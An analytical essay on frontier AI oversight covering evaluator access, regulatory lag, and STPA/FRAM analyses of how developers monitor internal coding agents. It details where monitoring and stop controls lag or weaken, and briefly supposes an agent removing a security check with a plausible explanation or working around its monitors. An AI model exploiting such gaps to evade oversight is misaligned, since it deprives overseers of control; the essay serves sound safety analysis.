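In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-level access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can demand cuts in categories agreed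 in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, according to Сизов's report for a Ukrainian news site, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may tell readers whether it thinks the cuts are justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what these terms mean in practice. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help rival developers. The Forum's letter would allow some of these redactions because it permits cuts that protect critical intellectual property. Readers know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

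METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. An urgent warning would have reached the public far too late, though Anthropic's staff could have heard METR's concerns earlier.

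OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's September pledge. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring records. Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This could hold back the informal remarks from which outsiders often first learn of a problem.

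The scope of an assessment matters as much as the assessor's access. METR will set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run, the company's largest of its kind. In an earlier account of its external testing, OpenAI said it had asked assessors to review its methods for some experiments rather than run their own, because few outsiders had the necessary infrastructure. That may be sensible when an experiment is expensive, but a company that chooses what assessors examine can keep them away from a problem without hiding anything.

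None of these agreements allows an assessor to stop a release. Assessors can inform the people at the company who decide, and can embarrass them by publishing their findings.

Illinois will go further. From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Developers will still choose their own auditors, which could create the same conflicts of interest as in financial auditing. Critics have already raised this objection to Anthropic's arrangement and want stronger government regulation.

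### What accident investigators can do that AI assessors cannot

Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change what it does. METR is more like an accident investigator, who finds out what happened and recommends changes, though METR lacks an investigator's legal powers.

The US National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a crash without the airline's permission. It can inspect the wreckage, demand records and call witnesses, and it decides which questions to pursue. It cannot ground aircraft, because that power belongs to the aviation regulator, but the transport secretary must respond within 90 days to any recommendation the Board addresses to the secretary. American law also keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less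 reason to dispute the wording.

METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face incident, read thousands of logs on laptops supplied by the company, IT之家 reports. It worked by agreement, so it had no right to logs the company might have preferred to withhold. An AI investigator with the Board's powers could demand those logs and decide for itself how far back to look, but it would still need a regulator able to act on its findings.

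Aviation regulators also set requirements for software before it is used in flight. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes software standards that require developers to document their work throughout so that authorities can audit it. A frontier developer cannot document a model's behaviour as completely, because much of it emerges in training, which is a reason to examine the training and monitoring records as well as the finished model.

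### Regulatory lag and the case for restraint

A law can arrive late because legislators need time to agree on it, companies get time to prepare, and regulators have to hire staff and learn how to use their powers. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models started a year later, and the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). National authorities lag too. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single points of contact for enforcement, although the deadline had been August 2025.

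METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on an index of AI capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, a two-year wait for enforcement would cover nearly four years of progress at the earlier pace, with a range of three to more than five years.

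Faster legislation also carries risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a lack of stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks. A mandatory test could soon be measuring the wrong thing, and developers might keep running it because the law requires it. In STPA's terms, a regulator's order can itself be an unsafe control action, for instance if it holds back a model that defenders need to repair vulnerable software.

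Overlapping rules also take up safety staff's time. A single cybersecurity incident could trigger reporting deadlines of five days in the EU, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, each with its own definition of what to report. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. A single national standard could reduce the duplication, but striking down state laws before one exists would mainly remove feedback.

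Opponents of new rules can also point to the courts. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards already carry some legal force in the United States, because judges can find a company negligent even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In 1932, a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not equipping it with a working radio, although most tugs had none. Under the threat of a lawsuit, companies can still choose their own precautions. But courts usually act after the harm, and Kierans and colleagues warn that the damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed what any industry could pay.

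These arguments are strongest against detailed rules on how to build a model, which may be out of date before anyone can enforce them. They are much weaker against duties to report incidents, keep records and let qualified outsiders inspect them. These duties also impose burdens, but without them regulators would know little more about the risks in five years than they do today.

### Who could slow everyone down?

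The highest level of the control structure is the state, or in Europe the EU. The AI Office can withdraw a model from the European market but cannot prevent its developer from using it in California. No public body can order the leading American and Chinese developers to slow down together. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to rivals, and a government that imposes a pause may fear losing ground to another state. The whole field can therefore move faster than any controller would choose, even when each acts reasonably within its own boundary.

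Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to a Straits Times headline. In aviation, a UN agency sets common standards, while states enforce them and investigate accidents. A similar arrangement for AI would require states to agree on what to measure and to let others check the results, but it would not require a world regulator.

If AI labs or their governments agreed on a series of capability limits, and a lab had to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, they would need a common measure of capability. Perplexity is one candidate. In November 2026, OpenAI released data on the perplexity of its models over time, a step Mowshowitz welcomed.

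Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each small piece of text, or token, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

**perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)**

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it takes little computation and does not require new tests as models improve. Different companies' results are comparable only if they use the same text and adjust for differences in how models divide it into tokens.

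However, perplexity would be a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. For example, a developer could make a model worse at predicting ordinary text without making it worse at breaking into computers. A limit on perplexity could also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research while barely changing its perplexity.

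Perplexity mainly reflects a model's initial training, but Bengio and colleagues found that improvements in AI already come increasingly from techniques applied afterwards. An index of test results has problems too. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the scores, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A limit based on such an index would invite disputes over the calculation just when someone had to decide whether to stop.

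Perplexity could still be useful as one sign of how fast models are improving. It should not be the only basis for deciding whether a lab may continue, because the safety constraint requires safeguards to match what a model can do. Checking that requires tests of specific dangerous abilities and of the safeguards, preferably by assessors who can see the training records. Even with a good measure, each lab would depend on its rivals to report honestly and to stop when they reached the limit.

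## Which control loops inside an AI developer are missing or weak?

A lab can stop at a limit only if someone inside it has the authority to order the stop and learns in time that it is needed. Outsiders know about these arrangements mostly from what developers publish. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues used such documents to reconstruct a frontier developer's internal control structure and look for gaps in it.

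They examined the internal deployment of a coding agent, a model that writes and runs code by itself over many steps. The agent can change the company's own software, including the programs that train, test and monitor models, so one mistake may weaken the safeguards against later ones. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* had earlier applied STPA to the narrower danger of an agent leaking an AI company's code.

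The developer in the study is a composite, based mainly on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, companies' published reports on their models' risks, and the laws of California and the EU. Carlucci and colleagues asked what could still go wrong if this developer already secured its models' weights, monitored its agents, had people review code, restricted what agents could reach, and gave staff a way to report concerns.

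### Control actions with no named controller

The analysis started with STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which Fleming introduced in a 2015 MIT thesis. Engineers use it early in a project, when they have only a written description of how the system will run. They turn the description into control loops, recording who acts, on what, and with what feedback. Then they check whether each loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate.

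AI developers do not publish a description of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public documents. Where the documents did not address a governance question, the researchers recorded an absence instead of guessing, except for practices so common in the industry that their omission would not be informative. They then compared the resulting requirements with outside research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative journalism, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. They turned every "unknown" into a request for disclosure.

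The reconstruction has 15 controllers: five AI systems (such as the monitor that reads agents' sessions), four pieces of infrastructure (such as access controls), and six human roles. A 21-row model lists what they control. It contains about 50 gaps and inconsistencies, mostly of two kinds. For monitoring and code review, the documents describe the loops in some detail, and the doubts are about whether the loops are fast enough and have enough staff. For governance, whole parts of the loop are missing. These six rows show the contrast:

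| Control action | Who takes it | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject code changes | Human reviewers | The code, an AI reviewer's comments, test results |
| Examine sessions that the monitor has flagged | A small audit team | Summaries of those sessions |
| Allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit | An executive-level safety officer | None stated |
| Maintain the policy on what a model may access | Nobody named | None stated |
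| Pause, restrict or replace a model when confidence in it falls | Nobody named | None stated |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | Nobody named | The incident itself |

Assessing the catastrophic risks of internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires is a fourth action without a named controller. California also requires incident reports, so someone at each company presumably does both jobs, but outsiders cannot tell who that is or what information that person receives.

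The documents describe four mechanisms that enforce rules on agents: access controls, a list of permitted commands, automated security tests, and restricted environments for running code. As with the access policy, they do not identify who writes or updates these rules. An access control can work perfectly and still enforce a list that has grown too permissive. Code reviewers are unlikely to notice, because they judge one change at a time rather than the combined effect of many exceptions.

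Carlucci and colleagues also found that the safety officer may widen a model's use before the audit is complete, but that the documents name no counterpart who may narrow it. This slightly overstates the gap, since another row of their own model lets the same officer "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when deciding how far to scale up. However, the documents give nobody the job of restricting a model that is already in use and has started to look unsafe. Faults in a running agent can appear between scheduled scaling decisions.

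### A stop order that comes too late

For the STPA part of the study, Carlucci and colleagues used a much simpler structure. A safety and security team oversees a software engineer and an AI agent. The engineer directs the agent, which changes the company's code. Both the engineer and the safety team can shut the agent down.

In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts the agent down only after it has produced something harmful. The study gives two main explanations, neither of which requires anything to break. In the first, the team recognises the problem but has to follow a decision procedure that takes too long. In the second, a warning exists but waits in a queue or never reaches the team.

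Such delays could arise when agents work for hours before anyone reviews what they did. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that human review of its internal coding agents followed about 30 minutes after an interaction ended. If an eight-hour run counts as one interaction, a harmful change made after the first hour would wait about seven and a half hours for review. By then, colleagues may have merged the code and other automated systems may have built on it. To remove the harm, the company would have to find and reverse everything that depended on the change, as well as shut down the agent.

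Staff capacity sets another limit. Anthropic's reviewers read roughly 30 summaries of flagged activity a week, after software filters out most alerts. OpenAI recorded about 1,000 moderately serious escalations in five months, or 45 to 50 a week. If a company runs ten times as many agents with the same reviewers, the reviewers must either look at a smaller share of cases or let software discard more of them. Carlucci and colleagues list it as a separate hazard when critical information reaches people only after automated filtering.

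Other scenarios involve the people in the loop. A controller may know that stopping is right but expect it to hurt them personally, or may assume that another team is handling the problem. After a few unnecessary shutdowns, colleagues are also less likely to comply with the next one.

OpenAI has since made this loop faster. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes automated detectors that run continuously while a model works. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags something worrying. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. In November, OpenAI added that it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's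 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Together, these targets give a rough worst case:

**30 minutes to alert + 30 minutes to decide + 35 seconds to stop ≈ 61 minutes**

That is a great improvement on seven and a half hours, but it is not guaranteed. The first 30 minutes are counted from when the monitoring system detects something, so the figure doesn't cover behaviour that the system misses. OpenAI has removed the human decision in one case, so that work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet.

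### How working controls can weaken together

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is meant for situations in which everyone does the job more or less properly. Erik Hollnagel set it out in a 2012 book. Analysts divide the work into functions and describe what each one requires and produces, including its resources, the rules that regulate it and the time available. They then connect the functions wherever the output of one affects another. Finally, they ask what happens if several functions vary at once, each within its acceptable range.

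Carlucci and colleagues mapped six functions. An engineer gives the agent a task, the agent writes code, staff and automated tests check the code before it joins the shared codebase, and a monitoring team looks over the agent's sessions. In the background, one group supplies the computing infrastructure and another sets the policies. The two most important features of this map are that the policy group's decisions affect the first four functions at once, and that the monitoring team may finish after the reviewers have accepted the code, too late for its warning to influence them.

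The study derives four patterns from the map.

Under pressure to work faster, managers grant exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but the same pressure loosens every control.

Suppose, for illustration, that three checks each miss one dangerous change in ten, and their misses are independent. Then one dangerous change in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each check loosens until it misses three in ten, 27 in 1,000 get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Tripling each check's miss rate therefore makes the combined miss rate 27 times higher. If the checks also come to miss mostly the same changes, the number that get through could approach 300 in 1,000.

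When the company upgrades its agent to a new model, its monitoring thresholds and reviewers' habits still fit the old one. This mismatch appears within a day and is greatest if staff start using the new model before the company has finished testing it.

**The agent's work becomes the standard.** An agent reads the existing codebase before it writes more, so as its own code, tests and documentation accumulate, they increasingly define what looks normal. If the agent tends to leave out a certain kind of security check, its tests will probably not cover that check either, and later agents will copy the omission.

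**Reviewers read the agent's explanation first.** Agents usually submit a proposed change with an explanation of what it does. If the agent writes that it removed a permission check because the check was redundant, the reviewer is likely to look for evidence that this is true instead of judging the code independently. Even an honest agent can give a wrong explanation, since it may have misjudged the check. More review time would not solve this, because the explanation anchors careful readers too.

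The model upgrade is the easiest of the four patterns to verify, because a company can compare the upgrade date with the day it last recalibrated its monitors. Verifying the others requires records over months, and Carlucci and colleagues recommend several measurements for this. They also discarded two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

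Hollnagel's method, FRAM, relies on watching people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work should go. FRAM also normally treats technology as steady and people as variable, an assumption the researchers had to drop because AI agents vary a great deal. Finally, it assumes that everyone is trying to do the job well, so the analysis would not cover an agent that deliberately worked around its monitors.

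### Who can stop a release?

Since Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI divide the power over a release as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the risks | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders |
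| Takes the final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
| Oversees the decision | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Pauses a suspicious run | Nobody named in the policy | Safety, security and research teams |

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and is newer than the version used in the study. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, puts the policy into practice and approves relevant development and deployment decisions. For each periodic risk report, the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. The policy fills part of the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found, because it identifies the two decision-makers, their powers and their source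 of information.

Since both have to approve a release, either could presumably block it by refusing. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. It also does not state who appoints the officer or who may dismiss them, which matters a good deal if the other approver runs the company.

The policy is also better suited to planned decisions than to emergencies. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. If it finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over all competitors, Anthropic promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The promise is worded as something "we" will do, and doesn't specify who would notice that the situation had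 arisen or who would order the delay.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group oversees the company's *Preparedness Framework* and can recommend approving a deployment, running more tests or adding safeguards. Leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, so the group cannot veto a deployment. Under the framework, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

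OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers some of the duties that the study could not assign. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code. It also refers to an incident response plan that includes reports to regulators. This establishes which company a regulator could hold responsible, but the public framework does not give the role of the person who would contact the regulator.

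The same framework is clearer about how it is updated. The Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness and several other executives may propose updates, and OpenAI's legal department manages them. Important changes go to board committees or boards for oversight. But even a well-described role depends on the people who fill it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

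OpenAI has named who should pause a suspicious run but not who may restart it, the reverse of the imbalance in the study. Restarting too early is one of the standard unsafe control actions, and the research team has an interest in getting its experiments running again. Three teams also share the duty to pause a run, so each may wait for another to act. A single duty officer, with the other teams as advisers, would avoid this.

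It is less clear whether Google DeepMind has a body with the power to stop a release. Carlucci and colleagues used the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 as one of their sources, but they do not identify such a body. Their findings should not count as evidence that none exists.

### Who can overrule the chief executive?

A company's board can usually overrule or replace its chief executive. How useful that power is for safety depends on when the board hears of a decision and who chooses its members.

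At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the risk report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. They must approve it beforehand only if the case for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other developers already create. This extra step makes sense because the argument gets easier to make as competitors become less careful, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to use it. In all other cases, a board that objects has to reverse a decision that the chief executive and the officer have already made and may have carried out.

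According to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost every other question, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They can give away most of their wealth without losing this control, which ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

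Public shareholders will therefore have almost no say. They could not force Anthropic to release a model that its leaders considered unsafe, and the founders' extra votes seem to have been intended partly to prevent such pressure. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter described the votes as a shield against outside shareholders. The same votes would let the founders defeat shareholders who thought the company was taking too many risks. Amodei, who helps decide whether to release a model, is one of the founders, who together control most shareholder votes.

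This leaves the Trust as the main check from outside management. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the Trust gained somewhat better feedback in April 2026, when it won the right to receive regular briefings, request an outside review of a risk report, and approve the choice of reviewer. But Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment, and the Trust's strongest control action is to elect different directors, which can change the company's direction over months but is too slow to stop a model that is already causing harm.

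Information can also reach the board from employees. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The board gets a quarterly summary of these reports and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, but Anthropic has a separate policy on such reports that may contain one.

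### What silence can and cannot prove

The same uncertainty affects many of the 50 gaps. When a control is unpublished, Carlucci and colleagues claim only that outsiders cannot verify it, not that it is absent. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 allow a partial test, because the company disclosed a good deal about its controls after the incident at Hugging Face.

A developer that has not described a power to pause its work may still have one, as OpenAI's actions showed. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused some of its research workloads that ran code or could reach the internet. In early August, a few days of tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reached that conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August it had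 also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. It did all this before it had finished assessing Astra, which it formally placed at the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development over safety concerns for the first time. Somebody clearly had the authority to stop a valuable project and used it. But OpenAI's account attributes the decision only to the company, so outsiders cannot tell who gave the order, whether the Safety Advisory Group had asked for it, or what would have happened if the leadership had disagreed.

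On monitoring, the public record erred in the other direction, making coverage look more complete than it was. OpenAI reported in March that it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In August it disclosed that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs and other work in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest uses. Both statements can be true because the 99.9% referred only to coding traffic, but a reader who took it as a measure of the whole company would have been badly misled. The study's assumption of "substantial" monitoring was reasonable given the documents, but it could not show which activities were unmonitored.

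These cases show that a control can be missing from a company's documents but work in practice, or the reverse. Two cases from one company are too few to establish how often a company has a working control that it doesn't document.

The use of a composite developer also makes the findings harder to apply to any one company. The 30-minute review delay comes from OpenAI and the figure of about 30 summaries a week from Anthropic. A company with both might have a serious problem even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does. Including one developer's safeguard in the composite can also hide its absence at another. Carlucci and colleagues present their findings as illustrations of what the methods can uncover, and advise each developer to repeat the analysis on its own control structure.

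The study lists other limits, including that different analysts could draw different diagrams from the same documents. Language models helped search the sources and suggest patterns. They also generated about 250 detailed loss scenarios, which another model grouped into some 30 types. People checked this work, but the models' suggestions may have influenced which dangers received attention. The study also does not rank its findings by likelihood or severity, because the necessary data are not public. For example, it finds that nobody is named to pause a failing model and that a reviewer may trust an agent's explanation too much, but it does not establish which problem a safety team should address first.

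A developer could answer several of these questions without revealing anything sensitive by publishing which role may pause a model, who may restart it, and how long the last unannounced drill took. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, already sets out separate controls for research, internal use and public release. Outside assessors with employee-level access could then watch a drill and check whether the person named in the developer's document gave the order.

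## Which control loops reach deployers, users and people affected?

Even when a developer knows who may pause a model, it still has to reach the people using it, often through another company's product. Many deployers connect to a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The developer runs the model, while the deployer writes the model's instructions, designs the user interface and decides what happens to each answer.

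### What a developer can impose

Developers set rules in their usage terms. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a policy that bans deceptive campaigns and misleading information about voting. Automated classifiers look for violations, and a team investigates coordinated abuse. These controls can stop misuse that is visible in a conversation, but they do little about wrong answers, because nobody breaks a rule when a voter asks for a registration deadline and gets the wrong date.

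A developer can also close a user's account or cut off a deployer. This is its strongest control action, but the developer has to know about the problem first.

Documentation can warn deployers of a model's weaknesses before they build anything with it. But the developer cannot test every deployer's task or know whether their staff read the warning. The EU AI Act will require organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as credit decisions, to keep logs and assign competent staff to oversee it, but these duties have not yet taken effect.

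Default safeguards are the hardest to trace, because some belong to the model and others to the product around it. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, to treat political views evenly, and that training affects the model wherever it is deployed. The company also instructs Claude to do this in a system prompt, a text that precedes every conversation on its consumer app, Claude.ai. The app shows a banner that directs people with questions about voter registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. A deployer that uses Claude through the API has to write its own instructions and add its own banner.

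### Wrong answers about voting

On 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterm elections, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools that Dewey Square Group had run for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. For one Michigan congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

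Anthropic responded that the testers had done part of their research through the API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable.

If Anthropic is right, a civic group that builds a voting guide on Claude may not get the protection that Anthropic's own users have. If the testers are right, the app's safeguards do little to make the answers more accurate, and people on Claude.ai were getting wrong dates too. Both could be partly right, because comparing only the answers would miss the banner, whose link to TurboVote makes a wrong deadline less dangerous.

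In the spring, Anthropic had tested how often its models searched the web when asked about elections. With search available, two Claude models used it for 92% and 95% of the prompts. The test did not measure whether they then gave the right date. If a deployer leaves search switched off, the models cannot look up current information this way.

NPR also ran its own test, in which five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but four of them later produced lists of names. Anthropic said it had recently improved how Claude handles such requests by changing the default instructions on Claude.ai. That change, too, is part of the app, so deployers would have to make a similar one themselves.

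### When anyone can download the model

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's remaining control:

| | Developer's own app | Deployer's product, through the API | Product built on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and notices | Developer writes them | Deployer writes them | Deployer writes them |
| What the developer can observe | Conversations, within its privacy rules | Requests and answers, as far as the contract allows | Only what others choose to report |
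| Correcting a fault | Developer changes the app or the model | Developer changes the model | Developer publishes a new version, which deployers may ignore |
| Stopping use | Developer closes accounts or the app | Developer cuts off the deployer | Developer has no technical means |

An early example involved Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) describes a test of election answers in which Llama 2 generated an answer saying that Californians could vote by text message, and made up a service called "Vote by Text". A Meta spokesperson responded that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not go to it with such questions. But public web chatbots, including Poe, were using it. Meta could improve the next version, but it could not put a warning on Poe's screen or make every operator switch to it.

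The developer can still attach a licence to the weights and sue anyone it catches breaking it. Day-to-day control passes to whoever runs each copy, which has some advantages for safety. A hospital with its own copy can keep patients' records on its own computers. It would also never receive a faulty update it hadn't asked for, and could return to an older version at once. But it would need staff who can test the model. If a hundred hospitals ran the same version, each might discover the same missing allergies separately, with nobody collecting their reports.

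### Where feedback stops

Users can report only the errors they recognise. A voter who believes a wrong deadline from a chatbot has no reason to complain until an election official turns them away, and even then may not think to tell the chatbot's developer.

Developers can look for patterns in conversations instead of waiting for reports. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% people asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic can learn from these figures how people use its app, but not how many voters received a wrong date or what people ask in products built by other companies.

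A deployer's logs can fill part of this gap, because the deployer may know what happened after the model answered. But the deployer has little reason to report a fault it has corrected unless its contract requires it to. The incident-reporting laws in California and New York apply to developers, so a regulator may never learn of a fault recorded only in a hospital's logs.

People affected by a decision are further still from the developer. A patient harmed by a faulty summary would probably complain to the hospital about the doctor. A lawsuit can force companies to disclose evidence, but the patient first has to suspect that a model was involved.

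### Mapping a welfare algorithm with the people around it

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use so that citizens can question them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) examined how well this works in a Dutch city whose register lists 18 algorithms in use. The study focused on Avola, a program far simpler than a frontier model. Avola applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises the caseworkers who decide on applications.

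Eight people took part: four city staff, two people from the office of the municipal ombudsman (who mediates between citizens and the city) and two from civil-society organisations. Six of them annotated a draft of the control structure in three-hour workshops. The researchers merged the six annotated drafts into one and used it for an STPA.

People added different things to the map depending on their work. City staff added the politicians who approve the system, and civil-society staff added other routes for complaints, such as the data protection authority and the courts. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them said the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

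The analysis found possible breaks at four points:

- *The caseworker's decision.* Caseworkers have the final say, but may trust Avola as a neutral application of the law and miss an error caused by outdated records. The register gives no information about their working conditions, such as time pressure.
- *Complaints.* A complaint goes to the caseworker who handled the application. The city does not track error rates, so several complaints with the same cause may look unrelated, and nobody asks the supplier for a correction.
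- *The ombudsman.* The city's assessment of risks to fundamental rights mentions "legal tests" of Avola without describing them, which leaves the ombudsman little to examine.
- *The courts.* The register states only that the city has assessed the risks. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment, which dismissed errors as too marginal to put a number on. Someone suing the city would therefore struggle to prove a pattern.

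These scenarios are hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment. The study covers one cooperative city, and neither benefit applicants nor Avola's developers took part. It is still a useful warning for frontier AI, because complaints about Avola may never lead to a correction even though it has a single task, a known owner and an entry in a public register. A complaint about a general-purpose model would often have to pass through a deployer as well.

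### Utah's prescribing pilots

Since October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been issuing first prescriptions for acne in Utah. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes its limits. It serves adults, offers only topical treatments, does not cover severe acne, and selects from treatments approved in advance. Physician review loosens in stages:

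| Stage | Who checks the prescriptions |
|---|---|
| First, limited to 100 patients | A physician approves each one before the patient receives it |
| Second, covering 500 patients | The AI issues them, and a physician reviews them daily |
| Third | A physician reviews a sample each week |

A daily review can come too late to stop a bad prescription, but with a skin cream there is usually still time to contact the patient. The stages are less suited to finding rare errors. If each patient has the same independent probability *p* of receiving a seriously unsuitable prescription, the chance that none of *n* patients receives one is:

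**(1 − p)ⁿ**

An error that affects one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of not occurring among the 100 patients in the first stage, but less than a 1% chance of not occurring among the 500 in the second. An error that affects one in 1,000 still has a 61% chance of not occurring among those 500. Once physicians review only a sample, the pilot has to rely more on patients to report problems.

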